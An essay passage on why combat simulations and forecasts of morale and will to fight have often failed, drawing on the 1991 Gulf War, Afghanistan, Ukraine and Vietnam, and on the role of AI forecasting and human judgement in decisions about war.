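After the war, newspapers praised Mearsheimer, who had used no model. His forecast of the war's duration was clearly better than most, since he expected victory within a week while Epstein and Posen expected it to take about three. His forecast of deaths stands out less than his reputation suggests, because "fewer than 1,000" is close to the bottom of Epstein's range. Other experts who used no model did badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), the defence consultant Edward Luttwak warned of thousands of deaths, and the Center for Defense Information predicted at least 10,000. With so many forecasters, somebody was likely to come close. The episode is good evidence against trusting the models of the time, but it hardly shows that unaided human judgement is better.

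Some of the errors came from not knowing how many troops Iraq had. Dupuy assumed 480,000, the public figure at the time. A US Air Force survey later put the number at no more than 336,000 when the bombing began, and at 200,000 to 220,000 by the ground offensive. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995), a political scientist's study of the Iraqi side, argues that it may have been under 200,000 from the start. It attributes the poor intelligence largely to Washington's political decision to ban reconnaissance flights over Iraq and occupied Kuwait, so as not to set off the war early. Some forecasts also changed a lot, possibly because of small changes in the assumptions. Epstein's first simulation, in September, had the United States and Saudi Arabia losing five or six armoured divisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Could Win, But at a Bloody Price, Analyst Says* (1990).

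Other errors came from missing rules. Davis and Blumenthal report that in November 1990 most of the models in use dealt almost exclusively with how American forces would defend, while the question was how they would attack. The models also assumed that the Iraqis would fight. Epstein later defended his model by saying that the Iraqis hadn't resisted. "My model is a model of war", he told the Los Angeles Times, and it did not apply if no war took place. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a president deciding whether to attack needs to know whether the other army will fight, and the model could not predict that.

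Iraq hardly adapted in 1991, so adaptation caused little trouble. It left its western flank open even though *Newsweek* had printed a map that closely matched the American plan. Mueller thinks that a few thousand determined soldiers in Kuwait City, or even a few hundred, could have forced the coalition into a bloody siege. Mearsheimer's forecast might then have looked reckless, even though his reasoning about the two armies would have been the same.

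### Morale as a multiplier

Dupuy tried harder than most modellers to include the human side of war. His Quantified Judgement Model adds up each force's firepower and multiplies the total by factors for circumstances such as terrain, defensive posture and surprise. A further multiplier, the combat effectiveness value, represents leadership, training and morale together. If one army has a value of 1.2 relative to another, 100 of its soldiers count as 120. Dupuy estimated these values by comparing the actual results of past battles with the results calculated from the other factors.

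There is a good argument for including a multiplier for troop quality. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to 1, which treats both armies as equally good, and that is usually wrong. Davis and Blumenthal, who are harsh about most Pentagon modelling, call Dupuy's historical work exceptionally valuable. They also note that the raw ratio of forces bore no relation to who won past battles, and that a pattern appears only after analysts adjust for terrain, preparation and the quality of the troops.

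A multiplier chosen to make the calculation fit a past battle also compensates for every other error in the calculation, so calling it "effectiveness" or "morale" doesn't show that morale was the cause. The multiplier may also be wrong for a new enemy or period. Lawrence (1996), in *How Attrition is Calculated in the QJM vs the TNDM*, notes that Dupuy's model computes losses one way for battles before 1900 and another way for later ones. An analyst can't be sure that the later rules still hold for a war with drones. Davis and Blumenthal conclude that such models are sometimes better at describing past battles than at predicting new ones, because analysts can't know some key values in advance.

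In March 1991 Dupuy listed three things he had misjudged in his forecast of the Gulf War: the effect of the bombing, how surprised the Iraqi forces would be, and how much more effective the coalition's troops were. With revised assumptions, his model gave 70 killed and 417 wounded in the ground war, quite close to the actual figures. But he revised the assumptions after he knew the result, and he didn't publish the details.

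A multiplier may also be the wrong kind of rule for morale. In the earlier example of 1,000 Blue and 1,200 Red soldiers, if low morale makes each Red soldier only 70% as effective as a Blue one, the two sides are almost equal. Red still wins a fight to the finish, with about 107 soldiers left after losing 91% of its force. By contrast, Mueller describes Iraqi soldiers who went home on leave before the war and never returned, and others who sat out the bombing some distance from their tanks and waited for someone to surrender to. The coalition took nearly 87,000 prisoners, and American troops buried 577 Iraqi dead. Low morale affected whether there would be a battle at all much more than how well each soldier shot. A breaking point represents this better than a multiplier, but it also needs a value, and the methods for estimating morale are weak.

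### What verification and validation can show

Engineers check a simulation in two ways. *Verification* is checking whether the program does what its designers intended. A program for Lanchester's equations passes if it leaves Red with 663 soldiers in the fight to the finish, even if real battles don't follow the equations. *Validation* is checking whether the model matches the real world closely enough for its purpose.

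Parts of a combat model can pass such a test. Engineers can fire a missile a hundred times and compare its range with the program's figure, or sail a ship past a radar. The same can't be done with wars, which are few and differ in terrain, weapons and armies. The Dupuy Institute's *I like to claim that we are three-for-three in our predictions* (2021) claims success for the institute's forecasts of losses in the Gulf War, the Bosnian peacekeeping mission and the 2003 Iraq war. But the Dupuy Institute (2017) had also asked how much three correct forecasts prove. If any knowledgeable expert would be right two times in three, three successes in a row would happen by luck about 30% of the time.

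The scoring is also open to dispute. The institute counts Dupuy's Gulf War prediction as a success because it came closer than most, but by the institute's own assessment, actual losses fell below his range, even with a margin of 50%. A proper test would need a rule, set beforehand, for what counts as correct.

Even the facts about a finished war may be too uncertain to test a model against. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tentatively estimated that 100,000 Iraqi soldiers died in the 1991 Gulf War, with a possible error of 50% or more, while Mueller thinks no more than a few thousand did. The causes of the Iraqi defeat are also disputed. American commanders said that six weeks of bombing had broken the Iraqis' morale, but Mueller argues that their will to fight had largely gone before the bombing began. A modeller who believes the commanders would add a rule that links bombing to morale,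 while one who believes Mueller would give the Iraqi army a low breaking point from the start. Both models could reproduce the result of the 1991 war but predict different outcomes for the next one.

Armed forces have often settled for a weaker check. Davis and Blumenthal found that military organisations accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or if it agreed with the impressions of the most senior relevant officer. They doubted that "validation" was the right word, because it suggests a certainty that no model of war can have. GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980), an earlier critique by the auditors of the US Congress, had put the Pentagon's spending on quantitative studies at about $250 million a year. In 2016 the Dupuy Institute judged that many of the questions Davis and Blumenthal raised were still unaddressed. The problem persists in ordinary staff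 work. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, mentions a US Army air defence unit that built its own AI tool after realising that its planning wargame was giving unrealistic loss estimates.

### Global 21

The US Naval War College recently used both simulation and AI analysis in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. The college ran the game in support of the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, with over 700 participants, for 20 hours a day over nine days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes the game. All three writers work in the college's wargaming department or helped to run the game, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

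The college used a set of simulation programs called Virtual Wizard for a narrow task, helping the umpires decide whether one side could find, locate and follow some of the other side's surface ships. This depends mostly on physics, and Compton and colleagues judge that the software made these results more realistic. They think simulation is worth using in a wargame where physics matters more than judgement.

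Even in this narrow role, Virtual Wizard changed the game. Umpires normally work out the results between turns, often overnight. The simulation needed exact courses, speeds and timings, which a fleet commander doesn't normally specify, so the college appointed some players as "Battle Watch" officers to make these tactical decisions while it ran. Analysts then had to separate the watch officers' decisions from the commanders' own. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to build games around what the software can process. For example, if the software models ships well but governments badly, a game about whether to go to war could gradually come to focus on ships.

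The AI was used for a different task, helping to work out what the game had shown. Analysts loaded the game's records into the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and it picked out findings relevant to the research questions. They kept these separate from the human analysts' findings, then compared the two sets. The college also tried several large language models. The tools could summarise a single file, but they had trouble when the record of one decision was split between a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes, or when three umpires used different names for the same ship. They also had trouble identifying which events mattered. A minor decision may expose a weakness that becomes important only several turns later, after the enemy has responded. Compton and colleagues conclude that AI can be "remarkably good at describing a wargame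 while remaining unreliable at analyzing one".

The article puts part of the blame on the college's own records. If every team used the same name for each ship and someone logged each decision with its time, reason and result, the tools would get a fairer test and human analysts would work faster. The article also limits its findings to the tools available on a secure network. It gives no figures for how often MAGE and the analysts agreed, so the size of the gap is unknown. Better records and newer models might close much of it, but better analysis would still only explain what happened in the game.

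### The case for simulations that cannot forecast

Many modellers would accept most of these criticisms but reply that their models were never meant to forecast. Before the Gulf War, Epstein and Posen warned in Stars and Stripes (1990) that unpredictable events could prove their projections wrong. Davis and Blumenthal want people to treat models less as "answer machines" than as a way to set out what they know and explore what follows from it.

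In the breaking-point example, the calculation can help two officers who disagree about whether Blue would win. It shows them that, given their other assumptions, the answer depends on whether Red will keep fighting after losing 31% of its troops. They still don't know whether it will, but they can ask people who have studied Red's army or look for a plan that works either way.

Vandiver's forecast is the best example from 1991. According to Government Executive, he estimated the quality of the whole Iraqi army rather than just its best units, and assumed that American forces would outmanoeuvre it. He made the forecast on the eve of the ground offensive, when he could draw on evidence from five weeks of bombing, and he admitted that luck may have played a part. The assumption about manoeuvre was his own, not a result of the model, but because he had stated it, others could have challenged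 it or rerun the model without it.

This works only if people can find the assumptions. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who built models himself, told Government Executive that he was often "horrified" when he worked out what went on inside the large ones. Some assumptions do not appear as numbers. In JANUS, soldiers never ran away because nobody had written a rule for it, so an officer who checked every input would not have found that assumption.

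People can also repeat the number without its assumptions. The early Pentagon figure of 20,000 to 30,000 casualties shocked the American public and became a benchmark in the debate over the war, although probably few people knew what plan it assumed. How much harm an overestimate does depends on the decision. Vandiver was content to overestimate the enemy when the question was how many troops and supplies to ship. But according to Government Executive, some American units advanced too cautiously after training in simulations where every enemy fought to the death, which helped part of Iraq's Republican Guard escape. Mueller adds that the overestimates delayed the ground offensive and led to bombing that was almost certainly unnecessary. He also sees a benefit in them, because the huge force they seemed to require frightened the Iraqi army into collapse without killing many of its soldiers.

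## Why morale and public will are hard to estimate

In 1990, it was much easier to count Iraq's tanks than to find out whether their crews would abandon them. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer, gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *On War* (1832). He wrote that an enemy's power to resist is the product of its total means and the strength of its will. Observers can estimate the means, which are largely a matter of numbers, but they can judge the will only roughly, from the strength of the motive behind it.

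Clausewitz described an enemy's power of resistance as the product of its means and its strength of will. If either is close to zero, so is the product. An army of 300,000 soldiers with no will to fight would therefore offer little resistance, as would a determined army with no weapons. Clausewitz probably didn't intend anyone to calculate this product, since he gave no unit for will and criticised writers who built theories of war only from things they could count.

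He called the factors they left out "moral" forces, meaning psychological more than ethical ones. The main ones are the commander's skill, the experience and courage of the troops, and their patriotic spirit. He thought these forces mattered more than physical ones, but declined to say which of the three generally matters most.

"Friction" is Clausewitz's word for the many small things that go wrong in war. A battalion consists of individuals, any of whom can hold it up. A messenger gets lost in fog, or rain turns a three-hour march into eight. Each mishap is trivial and nobody can foresee which ones will occur, but together they make an army achieve much less than it planned. They also wear down morale, since soldiers who have marched all night because somebody misread a map are less keen to attack in the morning. So even a commander who knew exactly how willing the troops were to fight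 on Monday couldn't be sure how willing they would be on Thursday.

### Soldiers, governments and populations

Clausewitz associated passion mainly with the people, courage and the play of chance with the commander and army, and political purpose with the government. One of these groups can be willing to fight when another is not. In 1991 Iraq's government ordered its army to hold Kuwait, but many soldiers went home. In the later years of the Vietnam War, American units kept fighting while the American public turned against the war. An accurate estimate of one group's will may therefore be of little use in predicting the outcome.

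The US Army paid RAND for the most systematic recent study of the subject, *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney et al., 2018). The study found no generally accepted definition of will to fight, morale, cohesion or discipline. It defined a force's will to fight as its disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed. Disposition is how likely soldiers are to do so, and decision is what they then do, so units with the same disposition can behave differently.

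RAND's military model has 29 factors and 61 subfactors at five levels: individual, unit, organisation, state and society. They range from a soldier's desire for revenge to corruption in the government. For a particular battle, analysts can add nine more, such as fatigue, terrain and the enemy's reputation. Connable (2022), in *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, suggests rating each factor from 1 to 20 and recording the evidence beside it. Some factors change slowly and need checking only occasionally, but others, such as food, ammunition and medical evacuation, can change during a single battle.

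Connable stresses that the model can explain will to fight but can't measure it. No factor is necessarily more important than another, so the model has no formula for combining the 29 ratings into a single score. Averaging them would often mislead. A unit rated 15 on every factor except leadership, where it gets 2, has a high average of about 14.6, but it might well flee under such leaders.

When RAND included will to fight as a factor in experimental combat simulations, the results always changed, sometimes by a lot. But to simulate a real army, an analyst still has to estimate its will to fight.

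*National Will to Fight*, a companion study by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, covers governments and uses 15 variables, including the stakes of the war, allies and popular support. It defines national will as a government's determination to keep going as the costs rise or the prospects worsen. Public will, a population's willingness to bear those costs, is only one influence on it. A dictator may be able to ignore public opinion for years, but an elected government usually can't. War on the Rocks criticised RAND's military project for concentrating on the battlefield, because the politics around a government often determine whether a war continues. The national study partly answers this criticism.

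The research has had limited effect on practice. In a 2026 editorial in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, Connable notes that the US armed forces as a whole still had no official definition of will to fight early that year. He also thinks it very unlikely that a reliable general model of will to fight will ever exist, because researchers don't agree on a model of human behaviour to base it on.

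### Five obstacles

Morale and public will are hard to estimate partly because there are few comparable wars, which also makes combat models hard to validate. RAND's researchers looked at conflicts from the First World War to Yemen's civil war, but even several dozen conflicts would be far too few to separate the effects of 29 factors, let alone show how they combine.

Morale and public will can't be measured directly, so analysts look at outward signs such as desertions and surrenders, which are easy to misread. In 1916 German intelligence officers saw French troops leaving the front line to rest and mistook them for deserters. The officers also found their French prisoners demoralised, but prisoners usually are. General von Falkenhayn, who already had a low opinion of French morale, concluded that one quick defeat would make France collapse, and attacked at Verdun. The French held throughout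 the ten-month battle.

People also hide what they feel. An enemy has good reason to look determined, and soldiers who plan to desert don't tell their officers. In a dictatorship, people answering an opinion poll may worry about who will read their answers. Allies conceal things too. According to Task & Purpose, corrupt officials in Afghanistan collected money for "ghost soldiers" who didn't exist, so even the reported size of the force that the United States was paying for was inflated.

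Even honest answers may not help, because each soldier's choice can depend on what the others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of dependence in riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and the same reasoning applies to armies. Suppose that in a garrison of 100 soldiers, one will leave whatever happens, another will leave after one soldier has gone, another after two, and so on, up to a soldier who will stay until 99 have gone. The first departure triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and this continues until the garrison is empty.

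A second garrison is identical except that the soldier who needed to see one departure now needs to see two. The first soldier leaves, nobody follows, and 99 stay at their posts. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first garrison and 49.51 in the second, so even a perfect survey of average morale would find practically no difference. An analyst can't find a breaking point like the one in the example of the Blue and Red armies by averaging the soldiers' attitudes, because it depends on the whole spread of thresholds and on what the soldiers can see of one another. Real soldiers don't have neat numerical thresholds, but the example explains how an army can look much the same for years and then disappear in days.

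Finally, the government making the estimate may also change the morale or public will it is estimating. If it cuts an ally's air support, the ally's soldiers may decide that they have lost. Bombing may frighten a population into giving up, or it may anger people who had not cared much about the war. Even the estimate can have an effect, since a government that expects its ally to collapse may withhold the weapons that would have prevented the collapse.

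### Afghanistan, 2021

The United States allocated nearly $90 billion to Afghanistan's security forces from 2002, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the inspector general Congress charged with overseeing Afghan reconstruction. In August 2021 the forces, about 300,000 strong on paper, collapsed during an 11-day Taliban offensive. VOA reports that they put up no significant resistance.

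American officials had expected the Afghan government to take longer to collapse, though they disagreed about how long. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said afterwards that estimates ranged from weeks to months and even years after the American departure, and that neither he nor anyone else had foreseen a collapse in 11 days. Senator Angus King recalled in *Senate Hearing 117-960* that witnesses had repeatedly told senators the government would last six months or a year after the troops left; it fell about two weeks before they finished leaving.

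Explanations for the Afghan army's collapse differ. President Biden described a failure of will when he said that Afghan leaders had fled and that the army had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight". SIGAR's interim report, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why the Afghan government collapsed after the US withdrawal* (2022), named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important single factor. Both can be true, because the forces depended on American support, and soldiers who lose their air cover and expect no resupply have good reasons to stop fighting. White (2024), in *Blind Spots*, a paper for the US intelligence services' university, describes much of the population and army as making a pragmatic decision to submit while their leaders fled for their lives.

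On this account, analysts needed to predict how Afghans would react to a decision made in Washington. Information about the Afghan army before the withdrawal could only partly help them do that.

It is also doubtful that anyone tried hard to estimate Afghan forces' will to fight. The Intercept (2023) quotes a comment on SIGAR's findings that people had been warning the US military about these problems for years. White cites Connable's account that the military paid for new methods of studying will to fight but resisted applying them to Afghanistan in any detail. White blames institutions more than methods. American agencies set targets such as the number of partner troops trained, and intelligence analysts mostly answer the questions their customers ask. Few customers asked what the trained soldiers would do after the Americans left. If White is right, a better forecasting tool would not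 have helped unless someone had used it.

### Ukraine, 2022

Six months later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake about Ukraine. King told the same Senate hearing in May 2022 that the committees had heard Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks. Ukraine held Kyiv, and the war went on for years.

Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. In March Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022). "That was a bad assessment on my part," he said. In May he told Senator Angus King that no formal assessment had said the Ukrainians lacked the will. Analysts had compared the two armies and doubted Ukraine's *capacity*. King replied that no assessment had said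 the Ukrainians did have the will, either.

Berrier's distinction is somewhat convenient, but it matters. Ukraine's survival in those weeks doesn't measure its will, because it also depended on how badly the Russian army performed. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, gave a more interesting account in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *A Conference on Today's Competitive Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). On her account, analysts were right that Putin was underestimating the resistance he would meet, but they failed to connect this part of their judgement about will to their judgement about capacity. The Russians expected a short operation, so they brought different equipment from what they would have brought for a long siege.

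The same agencies had correctly forecast the invasion. Many outsiders refused to believe Putin would order it because they thought it would be a terrible mistake. Haines's analysts tried to see the situation as Putin did, including his belief that most Ukrainians would welcome his army. They judged the intentions of one leader fairly well, with years of evidence about him, but badly misjudged how the war would go once tens of thousands of Ukrainians had to decide what to do.

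King believed that a better forecast would have led the United States to help Ukraine earlier. After the failed forecasts about Kabul and Kyiv, the National Intelligence Council began reviewing how the agencies assess will and capacity. Haines said in 2023 that they could improve but that there was "a limit to what you can do in this space".

### Body counts and the Tet offensive

In Vietnam the United States tried to get around this problem by counting enemy dead. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition. He aimed to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost more soldiers than it could replace, after which its leaders would presumably give up. The body count reported by units became a measure of progress.

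The usual criticism of the body count in Vietnam is that officers had an incentive to inflate it. But even an exact count would have measured only losses, and the strategy depended on how many losses Hanoi would accept. Enthoven and Smith, two former Pentagon analysts, explain in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the enemy started most of the fighting. It could therefore reduce its losses by attacking less, and stay below the crossover point, where losses would exceed replacements, for as long as it liked.

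Connable finds that the CIA's analysts described Hanoi's will accurately for twenty years. In 1968 they judged that North Vietnam had the will and the resources to go on fighting for a long time. Their estimates had little effect because policymakers preferred their own impression that they could break Hanoi's will. Connable suspects that the analysts might have persuaded them with a more visible method, because American decision-makers tend to treat written judgements as mere opinion. This explanation may be too generous to the policymakers, who also had strong political reasons not to believe the analysts.

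In November 1967, General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, said in Washington that the end of the war was beginning to come into view. In late January 1968, during the Tet holiday, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities across South Vietnam. North Vietnam's leaders had hoped to set off a general uprising in the South. Hardly anyone joined, and the attackers suffered such heavy losses that the offensive was an American success by body count.

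In the United States, the Tet Offensive discredited the official claims of progress. On 31 March 1968, President Johnson restricted the bombing of the North and announced that he would not run for re-election. Both governments had misjudged a population. Hanoi expected the South Vietnamese to rise up, and Washington had not prepared Americans for an enemy who could still attack throughout South Vietnam at once. But Tet was not the only reason Americans turned against the war. In October 1967, three months before the offensive, slightly more of Gallup's respondents called the war a mistake than disagreed.

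### Do casualties or prospects drive public support?

One explanation for the decline is that support falls as casualties mount. John Mueller, the political scientist who later studied Iraq's collapsing army, found a pattern of this kind in the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), he reported that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. As a formula, where *C* is the total number of casualties so far and *a* is a constant:

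support = a − 15 × log₁₀(C)

Support falls by 15 points when casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and by another 15 when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. A thousand casualties therefore reduce support much more at the start of a war than later. Doubling the total lowers support by about 4.5 points, whether it starts at 1,000 or 50,000.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler explain the decline differently. They surveyed Americans during the Iraq war, and in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) they argue that people will tolerate losses if they expect the war to succeed. Whether people thought the war was right also mattered, but the prospect of success had more effect on their tolerance of further casualties. On this view, Tet was so damaging because it made victory look remote.

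Survey evidence that expecting success makes people support a war may partly have cause and effect reversed. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman argued in 2007 that someone who supports a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, may say it is going well because they support it. The effects of casualties and expected success are also hard to separate, since most people take heavy casualties as a sign that a war is going badly. Tet doesn't show which mattered more because American deaths rose and hopes of victory fell at the same time.

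If Mueller is right, a government could estimate public support from an accurate casualty forecast. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, it must also predict what people will believe about the chances of winning, which depends on events, the press and what the government itself tells them. A president who promises an easy victory may raise support at first but make it more fragile.

### People failed at this too

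The record above shows that commanders misjudge morale too, so software's inability to estimate it is a weak argument for keeping them in charge, though a common one. Falkenhayn misjudged the French. In 1968 General Creighton Abrams, a very experienced officer, called South Vietnam's 18th Division "miserable". In 1975, as the country collapsed, the division held off a force three times its size at Xuan Loc. Abrams may have been right at the time, and the division may have improved. But Connable describes a general problem in Vietnam, where senior Americans visited some units and applied their impressions to the whole army.

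Failed estimates get more attention than accurate ones, so the human record is probably better than the famous cases suggest. The CIA's work on Hanoi also shows that people can sometimes estimate morale and public will well. Still, the relevant comparison is between the error rates of people and software on the same questions.

### What AI might do better

AI has some plausible advantages. A program can read far more than any intelligence section, including intercepted messages, local newspapers and social media in languages that few analysts know. It might detect that soldiers in several provinces have begun complaining about unpaid wages in the same week. It also has no career or earlier forecast to protect, although its training data may well contain the same assumptions that misled the experts. But people who know that somebody is listening will change what they say, and those who post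 online may be unlike those who fight.

Researchers have also tried having language models answer surveys in place of people. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, an early model, the backgrounds of real Americans and asked it to answer as they would. Its answers closely matched the patterns in real surveys. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, got averages from ChatGPT that were close to those of a large American survey, but the answers varied too little from one simulated person to the next and changed with small differences in the prompt's wording. Newer models may do better. Too little variation would be a serious defect in the garrison example, where the spread of the thresholds determines whether the soldiers stay. There is also much less data on soldiers in a provincial Afghan garrison than on Americans, who have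 answered surveys about politics for decades.

The strongest evidence for AI comes from forecasting tournaments. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such tournaments, reported that its professional human forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could pass its wider community of users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems roughly equal to the best human forecasters on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

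The Cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions run for at most about four months. But anyone who says that machines can't forecast human affairs has to explain these results. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies concedes that the models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from living. He thinks this matters less than he once did, because people often use intuition when they have no time for a full analysis, and a program can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One company's program read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

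It is uncertain how far this success extends to forecasting will to fight. The example questions in Hindustan Times concerned limits on data centres, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. None of these resembles the question of whether an army will hold its capital. Past frequencies are a weaker guide to what an army will do, and some of the most useful evidence is secret or in the heads of people who haven't yet decided how to act.

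Strategic decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. A president considering a withdrawal wants to know whether the ally's army would hold if the troops left, and whether it would hold if they stayed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. Analysts faced the same difficulty in Afghanistan, where a large part of what they had to estimate was the effect of American decisions.

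Researchers could test AI models more directly on will to fight. AI companies already test models by giving them only the information available before a past event and asking them to predict it. Researchers could do this with the evidence from early August 2021, but a current model would have learned during training that Kabul fell, so a fair test needs either an older model or a war still in progress. The test would also need many questions, such as whether the government will still hold each of several towns next month. If one surrender triggers the others, 30 correct answers may be little more than one lucky guess, so the test would have to cover several wars.

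One AI company produces such a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a panel of top human forecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000. At that price and speed, White's customers would have one less excuse for not asking about the will of an ally's army, even if the first answers were rather poor.

### What a commander learns by being there

Commanders may reply that they know things about their troops that no database can capture. An officer who walks through a position at night notices whether the sentries are alert, whether the jokes have stopped, and whether a sergeant answers a question or looks at his lieutenant first. Soldiers may also tell a trusted commander things they would never put in a message. Much of this is never entered into a computer, so even excellent software can't use it.

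This advantage is real but mostly local. The officer learns about one battalion, and the generals in Vietnam went wrong by generalising from such visits. A head of government or a theatre commander gets most information about morale second-hand, through reports that each level of command may have made more cheerful. A commander in the capital learns almost nothing about the enemy's soldiers in person. Since decisions on war and peace usually depend heavily on the enemy's will, the value of first-hand observation is a better reason to listen to officers at the front than to trust the person at the top.

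A stronger reply is that commanders can change morale as well as estimate it. Clausewitz wrote that as the troops' strength fails, the whole army comes to depend on the commander's will. Marine Corps University's *The Will to Fight* examines training, ideology and faith in leadership as reasons soldiers keep going. Leaders can also build morale before a war. In the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, Gilles Paché argues that Finland, with about 3.7 million people, deliberately built its will to resist the Soviet invasion of 1939 through training, civilian work on fortifications and trust in local leaders. Finland had to give up territory but kept its independence.

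Some of these tasks don't need a human leader. A program could identify units that are missing pay or ammunition and get it to them sooner, which might do more for morale than a speech. But soldiers also watch whether the person giving the orders shares the danger. Before the Russian invasion, someone at a private briefing asked US intelligence officials whether President Zelenskyy was a Churchill or an Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who fled Kabul, according to Sentinel Colorado (2022). Zelenskyy stayed in Kyiv and filmed himself there. Nobody can say how many Ukrainians fought because of it, but when each soldier's choice depends on what the others do, a leader's visible refusal to leave can matter a great deal. A program could not have set the same example because it would not have been in danger.

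## Why a better forecast does not settle the decision

Even if engineers solved these problems and a program could give a president the true odds of winning an offensive, accounting for the soldiers' morale, the president would still have to decide whether to order it. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They reason that AI mainly supplies predictions, which are one part of a decision, and that the other parts become more valuable as predictions become easier to obtain.

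### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data is information about the world. Prediction fills in missing information about the present as well as the future, so software that labels a blurred shape as a tank is also predicting. Judgement determines how much outcomes matter and which risks are acceptable. Action carries out the choice and produces new data. Soldiers know a similar cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Georgia Tech's *Lindsay Co-authors Article on AI, Warfare* quotes an example in which AI predicts rain and a person decides whether getting wet matters. Two people with the same forecast can sensibly differ about whether to take an umbrella if one is walking to a wedding and the other is coming home from a swim.

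In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay treat predictions and value judgements as complements, the economists' term for goods like bread and butter. People use bread and butter together, so cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Similarly, each new prediction is useful only if somebody works out what the possible outcomes are worth, so more predictions mean more of that work.

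*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) models a choice between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the circumstances. Judgement here means working out the risky action's payoff in each set of circumstances, which takes effort. Without a forecast, much of that effort is wasted, because the decision-maker can't tell which circumstances apply. In the model, prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. That condition may not hold in war. If a cabinet can't work out what a ceasefire would be worth, a better forecast of the enemy's reply may not help it much.

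War often lacks both good data and clear judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

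Lindsay therefore recommends AI for unglamorous work. The trade website OODA Loop quotes him as listing personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs.

In the table, strategy is a human task because data are sparse and judgement is difficult. The first reason may not last. Generals also struggle with sparse data, and recent forecasting tournaments suggest that software is catching up with people at estimating from limited evidence. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, acknowledged that AI suddenly seemed to be mastering human pursuits such as creative writing. The difficulty of judgement is a better reason, since more data won't settle what a government ought to want.

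Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect forces that adopt AI to become more complex, according to the abstract of their 2022 article (reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022). This conflicts with the hope that 20 people can replace 2,000. They reason that a commander can centralise decisions only when the judgement can be stated in advance. In medicine, some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends a lot on the patient. If most decisions in war are like choosing a treatment for diabetes, junior officers will have to make more judgements themselves, and armies will need more well-educated people.

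### An offensive with a 70% chance of success

A simple calculation shows how a forecast and a judgement combine. Let *p* be the probability that an offensive succeeds, *G* the value of success and *L* the cost of failure, and let holding the present line be worth 0. Then:

expected value of attacking = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a simulation gives an offensive a 70% chance of success, and the government values success at 100 and failure at −150. The expected value is 70 − 45 = +25, so the calculation favours attacking. If someone then points out that a failed offensive would also split the alliance, and the government lowers the value of failure to −300, the expected value falls to 70 − 90 = −20. The calculation now favours holding, although the forecast is still 70%.

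The choice reverses where the two terms are equal:

L = p × G / (1 − p)

If success is worth 100 and has a 70% chance, the attack is justified only if the harm from failure is below 70 / 0.3, or about 233 on the same scale. A better plan that raised the chance to 80% would raise that limit to 400, and at 90% it would be 900. But none of these percentages can be used to work out whether losing the alliance would bring the harm from failure to 300 or to 1,000.

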